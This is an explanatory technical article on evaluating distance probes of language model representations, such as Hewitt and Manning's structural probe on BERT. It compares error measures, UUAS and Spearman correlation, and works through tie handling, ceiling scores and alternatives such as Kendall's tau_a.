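# Rank-based evaluation of probes: Spearman correlation, soft ranking and the order of distances

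## Distance probes and how they are scored

A distance probe is a small trained map that recovers a structure, such as the parse tree of a sentence or a family tree, from the distances between vectors inside a neural network. Distance probes began in research on language models, as a way to look for grammar in networks that had not been taught any. Researchers often score them by Spearman correlation, which depends only on how well the order of the predicted distances matches the order of the true ones.

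A language model turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers and recomputes that list at every layer. The list for one word at one layer is a *representation*, which can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension per number. BERT, a Google language model that appears in much of this research, uses 768 numbers per word in its smaller version and 1,024 in its larger one. The representation of *cats* differs from sentence to sentence because each layer mixes in information from the surrounding words. *Schrödinger's tree*, an article on syntax and neural language models, distinguishes representations from behaviour, meaning the probabilities that a model assigns to its outputs. Anyone who runs the model can observe its behaviour, but studying its representations requires another tool because people can't interpret the numbers by reading them.

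The usual tool is a *probe*, a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the representations alone. The network stays frozen, so training changes only the probe's parameters. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) still describes this as the standard way to find out which properties a representation contains. In the notation of Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a network $f$ takes an input $x$ and produces a representation $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$, and the probe $g$ predicts a property $z$ from $f_l(x)$. In Belinkov's example, $f$ judges the sentiment of a text and $g$ predicts parts of speech. If $g$ does well, people usually conclude that the layer holds information about parts of speech, although Belinkov warns that a good score is harder to interpret than it looks.

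### From single labels to whole trees

A part of speech labels a single word, but much of grammar consists of relations between words, which can matter a good deal for predicting text. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the first distance probe, gives the example *The chef who went to the store was out of food*. The words *the store was out of food* appear consecutively, but the chef is the one without food. A model that links *was* to *chef* will predict that the chef stocks up and goes back to the restaurant, while one that links *was* to *store* will predict the wrong continuation, perhaps that the chef tries another shop.

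Linguists record these links in a dependency tree. Under the *Syntax* guidelines of Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, exactly one word is the head of the sentence and every other word depends on another word. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) objected that existing probes did not test whether a network represents entire trees. They described the tree by the distances between its words, because distances can also be measured between vectors.

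In the sentence *Dogs chase black cats*, the head is *chase*. *Dogs* and *cats* depend on *chase*, and *black* depends on *cats*, so the tree has three edges: chase–Dogs, chase–cats and cats–black. The *path distance* between two words is the number of edges on the shortest route between them, regardless of the direction of the edges. The route from *Dogs* to *black* runs through *chase* and *cats*, so the distance is 3. Words that are next to each other in the sentence can be more than one edge apart in the tree, as *chase* and *black* are, with a distance of 2. A path distance that comes from an annotated tree is called a *gold distance*, because "gold" is the field's word for the annotation that counts as correct.

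Turning a tree into distances loses only the grammatical labels and the direction of each edge. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* that undirected trees and tables of path distances correspond one to one. The table is made by counting the edges on the shortest path between each pair of words, and connecting every two words at distance 1 recovers the tree. Hewitt and Manning handle direction with a second probe that predicts each word's depth in the tree. The distances also directly reflect grammar. In the sentence about the chef, *chef* is at distance 1 from *was* and *store* is at distance 4, which is why the verb must agree in number with *chef* even though *store* is the nearer noun in the sentence.

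### The probe of Hewitt and Manning

Suppose a network did encode parse trees. The plain distances between its vectors would probably still not match the tree, because the same vectors have to carry word meaning, topic and much else. Hewitt and Manning therefore look for a part of the space in which the distances do match. Their probe consists of a single matrix $B$, which maps each representation to a new vector, usually a shorter one. The predicted distance between words $i$ and $j$, with representations $h_i$ and $h_j$, is

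$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \left(B(h_i - h_j)\right)^{T}\left(B(h_i - h_j)\right).$$

The probe subtracts one word's representation from the other's, multiplies the difference by $B$, and adds up the squared entries of the result. This sum is the squared straight-line distance between the two words after the mapping.

Training looks for the $B$ whose predictions come closest to the gold distances. If $d_{T_\ell}(w_i, w_j)$ is the gold distance between two words of sentence $\ell$, and $|s_\ell|$ is the number of words in that sentence, the quantity to minimise is

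$$\sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| \, d_{T_\ell}(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \, \right|.$$

The inner sum adds up the absolute differences between gold and predicted distance over all word pairs in a sentence. Dividing by the squared length turns that sum into an average. Otherwise long sentences would dominate, since a sentence of 40 words has 1,600 ordered pairs and a sentence of four words has 16. The outer sum adds up these averages over all sentences. Hewitt and Manning took their gold trees from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text, and fitted $B$ by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each entry of the matrix slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

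The probe uses the same matrix for every sentence. This makes the hypothesis strict, because a network could hold the information needed to parse each sentence in a form that no single linear map can extract. Hewitt and Manning concede that a deep network would almost certainly parse better as the probe, but they wanted to test the narrower claim that tree distance is a global property of the vector space. In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) treat the procedure as metric learning, the branch of machine learning that fits distance functions to data, and question why the map must be linear.

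The number of rows in $B$ caps the number of dimensions the probe can use. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, train with the same loss and fix the number of rows at 64. For the smaller BERT, $B$ is then a 64 by 768 matrix with 49,152 parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the network.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and left the reason to future work. Coenen and colleagues later offered a motivation, cited by Hall Maudslay and colleagues, based on how trees fit into Euclidean space. If a word has three neighbours in the tree, each neighbour is 1 away from that word and 2 away from the other neighbours. With ordinary distances, two neighbours can meet these conditions only by being on opposite sides of the central word, and three points cannot all be opposite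 one another. Squared distances can meet the conditions if every edge has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, because by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between any two words then equals the number of edges between them. In the running example, *chase* can be at (0, 0, 0), *Dogs* at (1, 0, 0), *cats* at (0, 1, 0) and *black* at (0, 1, 1). The squared distance from *Dogs* to *black* is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of edges between them.

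### Graphs other than parse trees

The formula applies beyond grammar to any set of items in which each item has a vector and each pair has a gold distance. Hewitt and Manning suggested looking for other kinds of graph.

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, give language models short descriptions of family trees, metro maps, layouts of objects, orderings of variables and social interactions. The items are now people, stations or objects, and the gold distance between two items is the length of the shortest path between them in the graph that the text describes. Related items tend to occur close together in a description, so a probe might pick up closeness in the text instead of distance in the graph. The researchers therefore append a question that lists all the items in a fixed order, and take the representations from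 that list.

Other researchers have applied distance probes to reasoning. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, ask models to write out the shortest path between two nodes of a small binary tree, and fit a linear map so that distances between the node vectors match distances in the tree. They apply the same approach to the steps of worked answers to mathematics problems. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, treat a proof as a graph whose nodes are premises, intermediate conclusions and the final answer. Their probe is related to the 2019 probe but differs in two ways. It applies a linear map to the entry-by-entry absolute differences between two vectors instead of computing a squared distance. Its gold distance is the length of the *longest* directed path between two steps, so pairs of steps on separate branches have no distance.

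### Error, edges and order

A trained probe outputs one number for each pair of items, and there is more than one way to compare those numbers with the gold distances. Suppose a probe produces the following predictions for *Dogs chase black cats*.

| Pair | Gold distance | Predicted distance | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs–chase | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dogs–black | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Dogs–cats | 2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
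| chase–black | 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| chase–cats | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| black–cats | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The most direct comparison is *error on raw values*, which measures how far predictions lie from their gold distances on average. The absolute errors in the table add up to 1.5, so the mean absolute error over six pairs is 0.25 of an edge. Dawes and colleagues use the mean squared error, which is 0.105 here. Squaring gives large errors more weight, and the pair Dogs–black alone accounts for more than half of that figure. Hewitt and Manning's training loss is also an error on raw values. For this sentence it is 0.1875, lower than the mean absolute error because dividing by the squared length also counts the four pairings of a word with itself, whose error is always zero.

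A second approach turns the predicted distances back into a tree and counts how many gold edges it recovers. It uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of edges with the smallest total distance that connects all the items. One way to build this tree is to go through the pairs from the shortest predicted distance to the longest, keeping each pair unless it would close a loop. In the example, this keeps black–cats (0.6), then Dogs–chase (0.9), then chase–cats (1.1), which together connect all four words. The share of the tree's edges that are gold edges is the *undirected unlabelled attachment score*, or UUAS. The probe in the example found all three gold edges, so its UUAS is 100%. If it had predicted 1.0 for chase–black, that pair would have replaced chase–cats in the tree, and the score would have dropped to two edges out of three.

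UUAS suits trees, because a spanning tree over $n$ items always has $n - 1$ edges. The proof graphs of Zhong and colleagues can branch and merge again, so they may have more than $n - 1$ edges. Zhong and colleagues rebuild the graph with a different procedure that also uses separate predictions of depth and adjacency, and report an F1 score for its edges. F1 combines the share of predicted edges that are correct with the share of gold edges that the procedure finds.

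The remaining kind of score is *rank correlation*. Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the numbers' ranks, meaning their positions when each list is sorted. Hewitt and Manning average it over sentences and call the result *distance Spearman*, or DSpr. It uses every pair of words, including pairs not joined by an edge. In the example, the pairs ordered from smallest to largest predicted distance are black–cats, Dogs–chase, chase–cats, chase–black, Dogs–cats and Dogs–black, and their gold distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Five of the six predicted values are wrong, but no two pairs with different gold distances are in the wrong order.

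## Why the order of distances is scored and not their values

If a probe predicts the wrong distances but puts them in the right order, the result may be mediocre or good, depending on whether the sizes of the predicted distances mean anything. There are good reasons to distrust the sizes, and the order alone captures much of a tree's structure. But it leaves out some information that certain claims about networks depend on.

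### Units

Measuring error on raw values assumes that a distance of 1 between vectors should represent one edge of the tree. Nothing in a language model's training sets that unit. BERT, for example, was trained to fill in missing words and was never given a tree. If every vector at one layer were ten times as long, and the weights that act on those vectors were a tenth as large, the next layer would receive the same numbers, but the distances between the vectors would be ten times as large.

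Multiplying the six predictions for *Dogs chase black cats* by 10 turns them into 9, 24, 20, 17, 11 and 6. The mean absolute error rises from 0.25 edges to about 12.8, but the order does not change. Black–cats is still the shortest pair and Dogs–black the longest, and the minimum spanning tree has the same three edges.

A score is *scale invariant* if it stays the same when one positive number multiplies all the predictions. Spearman correlation has this property and a stronger one, *monotone invariance*. If $\hat d$ is the list of predicted distances, $d$ the list of gold distances and $\varphi$ any strictly increasing function, then

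$$\rho\left(\varphi(\hat d),\, d\right) = \rho\left(\hat d,\, d\right),$$

where $\varphi$ acts on each prediction separately. An increasing function never swaps two predictions, so every prediction keeps its rank, and the correlation uses nothing but ranks.

For a probe like Hewitt and Manning's, the argument from units is weaker than it looks. The training loss is an error on raw values, so training would correct a stretch that is the same everywhere. Multiplying every entry of $B$ by a number $c$ multiplies every squared distance by $c^2$, so dividing the matrix by $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16, would undo the tenfold stretch.

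The probe uses one matrix for all sentences, so it cannot correct a scale that differs between them. If one edge corresponds to a squared distance of 1 in some sentences and 2 in others, any choice of $c$ leaves errors somewhere, even if the order within each sentence is perfect. The scale is also undetermined when the training loss does not set it. Diego-Simón and colleagues train their probe on a smoothed version of Spearman correlation, although the smoothing brings back some dependence on scale. They justify this choice by saying that it assumes neither a common scale nor equal spacing between distances.

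### Pearson correlation and curvature

Pearson correlation does not depend on the units of the predictions. It subtracts the mean from each list and divides by the spread, so multiplying all predictions by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the score. But it measures how closely the two lists follow a straight line, so a transformation that bends the line changes the score. The table applies three transformations to the predictions from the example.

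| Predictions | Mean absolute error | Pearson correlation | UUAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 0.25 | 0.95 | 100% |
| Multiplied by 10 | 12.83 | 0.95 | 100% |
| Square roots | 0.51 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Squares | 1.12 | 0.98 | 100% |

Spearman correlation is the same in all four rows. Squaring happens to improve the Pearson correlation here. The average predictions for gold distances of 1, 2 and 3 are 0.87, 1.85 and 2.4, so the second gap is smaller than the first, and squaring makes the two gaps more nearly equal.

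Pearson and Spearman correlation differ little when the relation between vector distance and tree distance curves gently. For ten pairs with gold distances from 1 to 10, the Pearson correlation is still 0.99 if each prediction is the square root of the gold distance. It falls to 0.80 if the prediction doubles with each extra edge, while Spearman correlation is 1 in both cases. So the choice between the two matters mostly when the relation curves sharply or its shape is unknown in advance.

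### Squared and plain distances

One reason to expect a bend is geometric. The words of *Dogs chase black cats* form a chain in the tree, from *Dogs* through *chase* and *cats* to *black*. Plain distances can fit a chain exactly, with the four words at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Adding *today* at the end of the sentence, as a dependent of *chase*, breaks this arrangement because *chase* then has three neighbours.

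For a flat space to reproduce the distances in a tree exactly, any two neighbours of a word must lie on opposite sides of it, which is impossible when the word has three neighbours. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) proves that adding dimensions does not help. Chains, in which no word has more than two neighbours, are the only trees whose distances a flat space can reproduce exactly.

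If all three neighbours are at distance 1 from *chase*, they are farthest apart when spread evenly around it in a plane, at angles of 120 degrees. They are then about 1.73 from each other. With eleven neighbours, at least two must be within 1.48 of each other. In both cases the best arrangement still gets the order right, because the neighbours are farther from each other than from *chase*. An error measure on plain distances would therefore penalise the network for a shortfall that no arrangement of vectors could avoid.

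Squared distances can match tree distances exactly, because every tree can be arranged with perpendicular edges of length 1. Coenen and colleagues build this arrangement outwards from the head of the sentence, giving each additional word its own direction. With *chase* at the origin, its three neighbours can be at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the squared distance between any two of them is exactly 2. A tree of $n$ words needs $n - 1$ dimensions, so a probe with 64 rows can fit any single tree of up to 65 words.

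The square is also the lowest power that allows an exact arrangement of every tree. Coenen and colleagues prove that for every power below 2, some tree with enough branches has none. With the power 1.5, for instance, any two neighbours of the same word would have to be 1.59 apart. Four neighbours can be placed that way, but among any five, some pair is at most 1.58 apart. Powers above 2 always allow an exact arrangement, although Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of it.

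A rank score makes it unnecessary to choose between plain and squared distances, because squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers. Hewitt and Manning note in their appendix that taking the square root of every prediction after training leaves the order, the recovered tree and all their reported scores unchanged. Only the match with the exact tree distances is lost. Diego-Simón and colleagues use the plain distance, and their scores would be identical if they squared it at evaluation. This holds when both distances are computed from the same trained matrix. Training on squared distances and training on plain distances can produce different matrices, which can also give different orders.

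Another response to the geometric problem is to use probes that measure distance in a hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows so fast with radius that branching trees fit easily. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) takes this approach and suggests that flat probes may underestimate the syntax in BERT because they cannot model trees. That explanation needs qualifying, because trees fit exactly into flat space when the distances are squared and there are enough dimensions. There may still be no linear map that takes BERT's own vectors close to that arrangement. A rank score is practical for comparing the two kinds of probe because it doesn't require agreement on how to convert hyperbolic distances into flat ones.

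### Recovering a tree from order alone

UUAS counts edges, but it depends only on the order of the distances. Building a minimum spanning tree uses the distances only to sort the pairs, so the UUAS column in the table never changes.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that the whole tree can be recovered from the order of the gold distances alone. The pairs at distance 1 come first in the sorted list. They are the edges of the tree, so they connect every word without forming a loop. The distance values can be recovered too. Every whole number up to the largest distance occurs somewhere in the tree, so the pairs at the lowest level are one edge apart, those at the next level are two edges apart, and so on. When gold distances count edges, replacing the values with their order therefore loses no information, as long as equal distances stay equal.

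The tree comes out right as long as each word's predicted distances to the other words are in the right order, even if the order across the whole sentence is wrong. This matters because Hewitt and Manning correlate the distances of one word at a time. Consider chase–cats, which is an edge, and Dogs–black, which is not. The two pairs share no word, so they never appear in the same word's list of distances. But from *cats*, *chase* is nearer than *Dogs*, so chase–cats is shorter than Dogs–cats. From *Dogs*, *cats* is nearer than *black*, so Dogs–cats is shorter than Dogs–black. At most two such steps show that any pair without an edge is longer than every edge on the path between its words, so by the time the procedure reaches that pair, adding it would close a loop.

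Recovering the tree requires much less than the full order of distances. Hall Maudslay and colleagues observe that a probe could simply mark each pair of words as near or far, and the spanning-tree procedure would still recover the tree. UUAS and Spearman correlation both score order, but they use different comparisons. UUAS depends on whether edges come before the pairs that compete with them, while Spearman correlation also depends on whether a distance of 4 comes before a distance of 7. Hall Maudslay and colleagues see no a priori reason to prefer the correlation and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new score. The arguments from units and geometry are not enough, because they support UUAS equally well. Justifying the correlation requires arguing that the distances between unconnected words matter in themselves.

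### Nonmetric scaling

Psychologists used rank order long before researchers began probing neural networks. In many experiments, people judge how different two colours or sounds are. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) explains that experimenters often cannot measure the size of these differences but consider their rank order more reliable. *Multidimensional scaling* turns such judgements into a map, with one point per item and larger distances between items that seem less alike. In 1962, Roger Shepard proposed a nonmetric version that looks for points whose distances match the judgements after some order-preserving transformation.

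Two years later Kruskal, in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, complained that earlier approaches had left it vague in what sense distances and judgements should correspond. His answer was a monotone relation, together with a measure of how far a map departs from one. If $\delta_{ij}$ is the reported dissimilarity of two items and $d_{ij}$ the distance between their points, this measure, the *stress*, is

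$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j} \left(g(\delta_{ij}) - d_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}},$$

where $g$ can be any function that never decreases. Kruskal's procedure alternates between two steps. It holds the points still and finds the $g$ that fits best, then holds $g$ still and moves the points to lower the stress. The denominator prevents the procedure from winning cheaply by shrinking the whole map.

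With the gold distances as dissimilarities and the predictions as distances, the example probe has zero Kruskal stress, provided that pairs with equal gold distances may receive different fitted values. However, a distance probe has less freedom than multidimensional scaling, which can place each point anywhere. The probe can only apply one linear map to vectors that the network has already computed.

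The doubtful numbers in the psychologist's experiment are the data, the judgements that people report, whereas in probing they come from the network. The gold distances are exact counts of edges. The precedent therefore supports reading vector distances cautiously, but it gives no reason to discard the size of gold distances.

Shepard's proposal raised a mathematical problem that took half a century to settle: how much of a map is determined by the order of its distances. A single comparison determines little. If a point between 0 and 1 is closer to 0 than to 1, it can be anywhere below 0.5. Adding an item at 0.5 narrows the range, because comparing the point's distances to 0 and 0.5 shows whether it is below 0.25. In more dimensions, each comparison places a point on one side of a plane halfway between two others. Adding items adds more planes, which shrink the region where each point can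 be.

The order of distances cannot determine a map's location, orientation or overall size, because moving, rotating, reflecting or uniformly stretching the map (a *similarity transformation*) leaves every comparison unchanged. Shepard argued in 1966 that order determines everything else if the items fill the whole space. Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023) retell the argument in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding*. Points at the same distance from a centre form a sphere. A rearrangement that preserves the order of distances keeps equal distances equal, so it turns every sphere into a sphere. The only rearrangements that do this are similarity transformations and those that involve an inversion, which swaps points near a sphere's centre with points far away. An inversion changes the order of distances, so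 only similarity transformations remain.

Real data consist of finitely many items. *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (Kleindessner and Luxburg, 2014) proved a conjecture from the 1960s that knowing all the comparisons between distances determines a large finite set of points approximately, up to a similarity transformation. The proof assumes that the points lie in a bounded, connected, open region of a space with a fixed number of dimensions, that the region has a reasonable shape (such as a union of finitely many balls), and that the points fill it ever more densely. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) relaxed the condition on shape and showed that comparisons between pairs that share an item are enough. Arias-Castro and colleagues later dropped the requirement that the region be open and connected, so long as the points become dense in some part of the space. *Theoretical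 Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (Coda and Arias-Castro, 2026) extended the result to points on a sphere compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The sphere fixes the scale, so only rotation and reflection are left undetermined.

These theorems give only limited support to an argument for rank scores. Arias-Castro also shows that when all pairs of distances can be compared, the error of the reconstruction is at most a constant times the largest gap between the points. In $d$ dimensions, this gap shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/d}$ as the number of points $n$ grows. Halving it takes at least four times as many points in a plane, and at least $2^{64}$ times as many (about 18 billion billion) in the 64 dimensions of a typical probe, whereas Diego-Simón and colleagues draw the entities of each graph from a pool of 13 names.

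The theorems don't apply to parse trees, because in the exact arrangement of Coenen and colleagues every new word needs a new dimension, so the words never fill a region. The order then determines the positions of the vectors only loosely. For example, if a centre has three neighbours, each at distance 1 from it and with equal angles between them, every angle above 60 and up to 120 degrees gives the same order, ties included, while the distance between two neighbours ranges from just over 1 to 1.73. The order still determines the tree exactly, so for parse trees the case for scoring order has to rest on the spanning-tree argument.

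### What order leaves out

A probe that predicted 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 for words one, two and three edges apart would have a perfect order and a UUAS of 100%. But its predictions would be nearly useless for reading off the number of edges, and a disturbance of 0.02 could scramble their order. Order scores don't detect these problems because their monotone invariance prevents them from measuring calibration, the agreement between predicted and true sizes.

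Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the distances are equally spaced. In the exact arrangement, the squared distance between two words is the sum of the squared lengths of the edges between them. The example probe comes fairly close, since its three edges add up to 2.6 and it predicts 2.4 for Dogs–black. If a probe instead predicted 2 for one edge, 4 for two and 8 for three, the order would again be perfect. But three edges would add up to 6, not 8, so they could not be perpendicular. A high rank correlation is therefore compatible with the geometry that Coenen and colleagues describe and with many others.

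Hewitt and Manning's original claim about BERT concerns values, because they count a tree as embedded if the squared distance between two word vectors corresponds to the number of edges between the words. But the scores they report would be the same for the plain distance, which cannot equal the number of edges in any tree that branches. The scores therefore support only the weaker claim that vector distance increases with tree distance. Showing that the squared distance equals the number of edges requires an error measure, such as the training loss computed on new sentences.

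Coenen and colleagues measured the distances themselves. They applied Hewitt and Manning's matrix to vectors from layer 16 of the larger BERT and averaged the squared length of the edges for each grammatical relation. Every edge has length 1 in the gold trees, but these averages ranged from about 1.2, for relations such as verb and particle, to about 2.5, for relations such as passive verb and auxiliary. They take this variation as a sign that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks.

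A rank score would reflect this variation only in part. It is unaffected by every average being above 1. The most extreme differences do lower the correlation, because they put pairs in the wrong order. For example, two perpendicular edges of squared length 1.2 make a squared distance of 2.4, which is less than a single edge of 2.5. An edge of 2.3 would still come before that two-edge path, so their order would be the same as if every edge had length 1.

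Hewitt and Manning's correlation also loses comparisons between sentences, because it never compares a distance in one sentence with a distance in another. A predicted distance of 3 could mean one edge in a short sentence and three in a long one without affecting the score, even though the hypothesis is that all sentences share one geometry. Ranking the pairs from all sentences in one list would reveal this inconsistency without assuming any unit. Testing for a common unit requires raw error. If the probe's training did not fix the unit, that error is meaningful only after fitting a single scaling factor to all the sentences together, since a separate factor for each sentence would hide the differences in unit that the test is meant to detect.

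## Computing the Spearman correlation of two sets of distances

Spearman correlation is simple to compute when neither list contains *ties*, or equal values. Tree distances contain ties because a tree with $n$ nodes has $n-1$ pairs at distance 1. For example, the six pairs of words in *Dogs chase black cats* have only three different gold distances. How a formula handles ties affects the score of every distance probe.

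### Mid-ranks

The usual method gives tied values the average of the ranks they would occupy, known as their *mid-rank*. In the example, the three pairs with a gold distance of 1 occupy ranks 1, 2 and 3, so each gets a rank of 2. The two pairs at distance 2 occupy ranks 4 and 5 and get 4.5 each, and Dogs–black gets 6. The predictions are all different, so they get the ranks 1 to 6.

| Pair | Gold distance | Gold mid-rank | Predicted distance | Predicted rank |
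|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs–chase | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Dogs–black | 3 | 6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Dogs–cats | 2 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 5 |
| chase–black | 2 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 4 |
| chase–cats | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 3 |
| black–cats | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the two columns of ranks. If $r_i$ is the gold mid-rank of pair $i$, $s_i$ its predicted rank and $N$ the number of pairs, both columns have the mean $m = (N+1)/2$, and

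$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - m)(s_i - m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - m)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - m)^2}}.$$

Here $m$ is 3.5, the numerator is 15, and the two sums under the root are 15 and 17.5. The score is $15/\sqrt{15 \times 17.5}$, or 0.926.

The probe ordered all pairs with different gold distances correctly, and its Spearman correlation is below 1 only because of ties. The three edges have equal gold distances, but the probe predicts 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 for them, so the ranks cannot lie on a straight line. The documentation of MindNLP, a software library for language processing, states that a perfectly monotone relation gives a perfect score on the condition that no values repeat.

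A shorter formula is also in circulation. With $d_i = r_i - s_i$, it reads

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

The shortcut follows from the full formula if each column contains every whole number from 1 to $N$ exactly once. The squared deviations from the mean then add up to $N(N^2-1)/12$ in both columns, and only the differences between ranks remain to be computed. Ties make that sum smaller (15 instead of 17.5 for the gold distances), so the shortcut divides by the wrong number. *On the Empirical Agreement Between Compression and Program-Execution Approaches to Algorithmic Complexity* therefore restricts the shortcut to data without ties and otherwise uses the correlation of the ranks. Wolfram likewise documents its Spearman function as equivalent to the ordinary correlation of tie-corrected ranks.

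In the running example the mistake is harmless, since the shortcut gives 0.929. It is serious on a *star*, a tree in which one node is joined to all the others. On a star with ten nodes, the shortcut gives 0.74 for a probe with perfectly ordered, untied predictions and 0.76 for a probe that predicts the same distance for every pair. The constant probe's Spearman correlation is undefined, because its predictions have no spread and the full formula would divide by zero.

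*Rank Order Coding*, a study of recordings from the retina, adjusts the shortcut by adding $t(t^2-1)/12$ to the sum of squared differences for every group of $t$ tied values. In the example this adds 2 and 0.5, and the score becomes 0.857. This is the average score that would result from breaking every tie at random. It still differs from the correlation of the mid-ranks, although the study presents both formulas as the same coefficient.

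### The ceiling for untied predictions

Distances between a network's vectors are almost never exactly equal, so usually, as in the example, the gold distances contain ties and the predicted distances don't. The highest possible Spearman correlation then depends only on the gold distances.

Without ties, the squared deviations of the gold ranks would add up to $(N^3-N)/12$. Replacing $t$ consecutive ranks by their average removes $(t^3-t)/12$ from that sum, since this is how much $t$ consecutive whole numbers vary around their own mean. Call what remains $G$, and call the untied sum for the predictions $P$. If the order is perfect, the predicted ranks within each tied group average out to exactly the group's mid-rank, which makes the numerator of the correlation equal to $G$. No other order makes it larger. The highest score is therefore $G/\sqrt{GP} = \sqrt{G/P}$, or

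$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\sum (t^3 - t)}{N^3 - N}},$$

where the sum runs over the groups of tied gold distances and $t$ is the number of pairs in a group. The groups in the example have sizes 3, 2 and 1, which contribute 24, 6 and 0. Dividing 30 by 210 and carrying on gives 0.926, so the example probe already has the highest score that untied predictions can get.

| Tree | Pairs at distance 1, 2, 3 and so on | Ceiling |
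|---|---|---|
| Chain of 4 nodes | 3, 2, 1 | 0.93 |
| Chain of 10 nodes | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.99 |
| Two joined hubs, each with 4 further neighbours | 9, 20, 16 | 0.93 |
| Star of 10 nodes | 9, 36 | 0.69 |
| Star of 40 nodes | 39, 741 | 0.38 |

The pairs in a chain are spread over many distances, so ties lower its maximum score only a little. A star has only two distances, and as it grows, nearly all of its pairs are tied at one of them. A score of 0.69 is therefore the best possible on a ten-node star but a sign of many errors on a ten-node chain. No probe could fully close the gap between 1 and a published average, such as the 0.87 that Hewitt and Manning report for one layer of BERT.

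This matters when comparing scores across kinds of structure. In Diego-Simón and colleagues' data, the orderings of variables are chains, while the family trees and metro maps can branch, so equal scores in two of these domains need not mean equally good predictions. The scores fall as the graphs gain entities. Ties cannot explain this fall in the orderings, because the ceiling for a chain rises with its length.

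Dividing a score by its ceiling gives 1 for a perfect order on any tree and −1 for a perfectly reversed one. On a star, the corrected score is $2A - 1$, where $A$ is the chance that a randomly chosen edge has a shorter predicted distance than a randomly chosen pair without an edge. The correction equalises only the maximum score across trees. A perfect score on a star still requires only separating edges from pairs without an edge, whereas on a ten-node chain it requires putting nine levels of distance in order.

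### What neuroscientists recommend for ties

Ties can also occur in the predicted distances. In *representational similarity analysis*, neuroscientists record brain activity while people look at a set of images, compute the distance between the activity patterns for every two images, and compare this matrix of distances with the matrix that a model predicts. Some categorical models predict one small distance within categories and one large distance between them, so many of their predictions are tied.

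In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) simulated 12 subjects' responses to 92 images by adding noise to a known set of activity patterns. Spearman correlation ranked two categorical models significantly above the model that had generated the data, which should have ranked first in any comparison.

A coarse model can outscore a detailed one that carries more information. Suppose the coarse model divides a long list of pairs in half, predicting one low value for the first half and one high value for the second, and the measured distances respect this division perfectly. By the formula for the ceiling, it scores $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87. The detailed model makes the same division and also predicts an order within each half. If that order correlates with the measured one at $w$, the detailed model scores $0.75 + 0.25w$. With noisy measurements,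 $w$ might be 0.3, which gives a score of 0.825, lower than the coarse model's even though the extra predictions carry real information. The detailed model needs a $w$ above 0.46 to score higher. Ties reduce the spread of the coarse model's ranks, and since the correlation divides by that spread, the coarse model is penalized too little for the comparisons it avoids.

Nili and colleagues recommend *Kendall's $\tau_a$* when some models predict ties. It takes every two entries of the list and checks whether both lists put them in the same order:

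$$\tau_a = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

A comparison of two distances is concordant if both lists agree on which is larger and discordant if they disagree. Ties count as neither, but they stay in the denominator of $\tau_a$, so a tie adds nothing to a model's score. The six distances of the running example allow 15 comparisons. Four are ties in the gold distances and the other 11 are concordant, so $\tau_a$ is 11/15, or 0.73. The variants $\tau_b$ and $\tau_c$ adjust for ties and are more likely than $\tau_a$ to favour simplified models. Nili and colleagues warn that Matlab's built-in function computes $\tau_b$.

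Their simulation singled out the true model correctly with $\tau_a$, but the coefficient takes much longer to compute than Spearman correlation. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, now prefer the expected Spearman correlation under random tie-breaking, which they call $\rho_a$. It keeps the numerator of the mid-rank formula and divides by the spread that untied ranks would have:

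$$\rho_a = \frac{12 \sum_i (r_i - m)(s_i - m)}{N^3 - N}.$$

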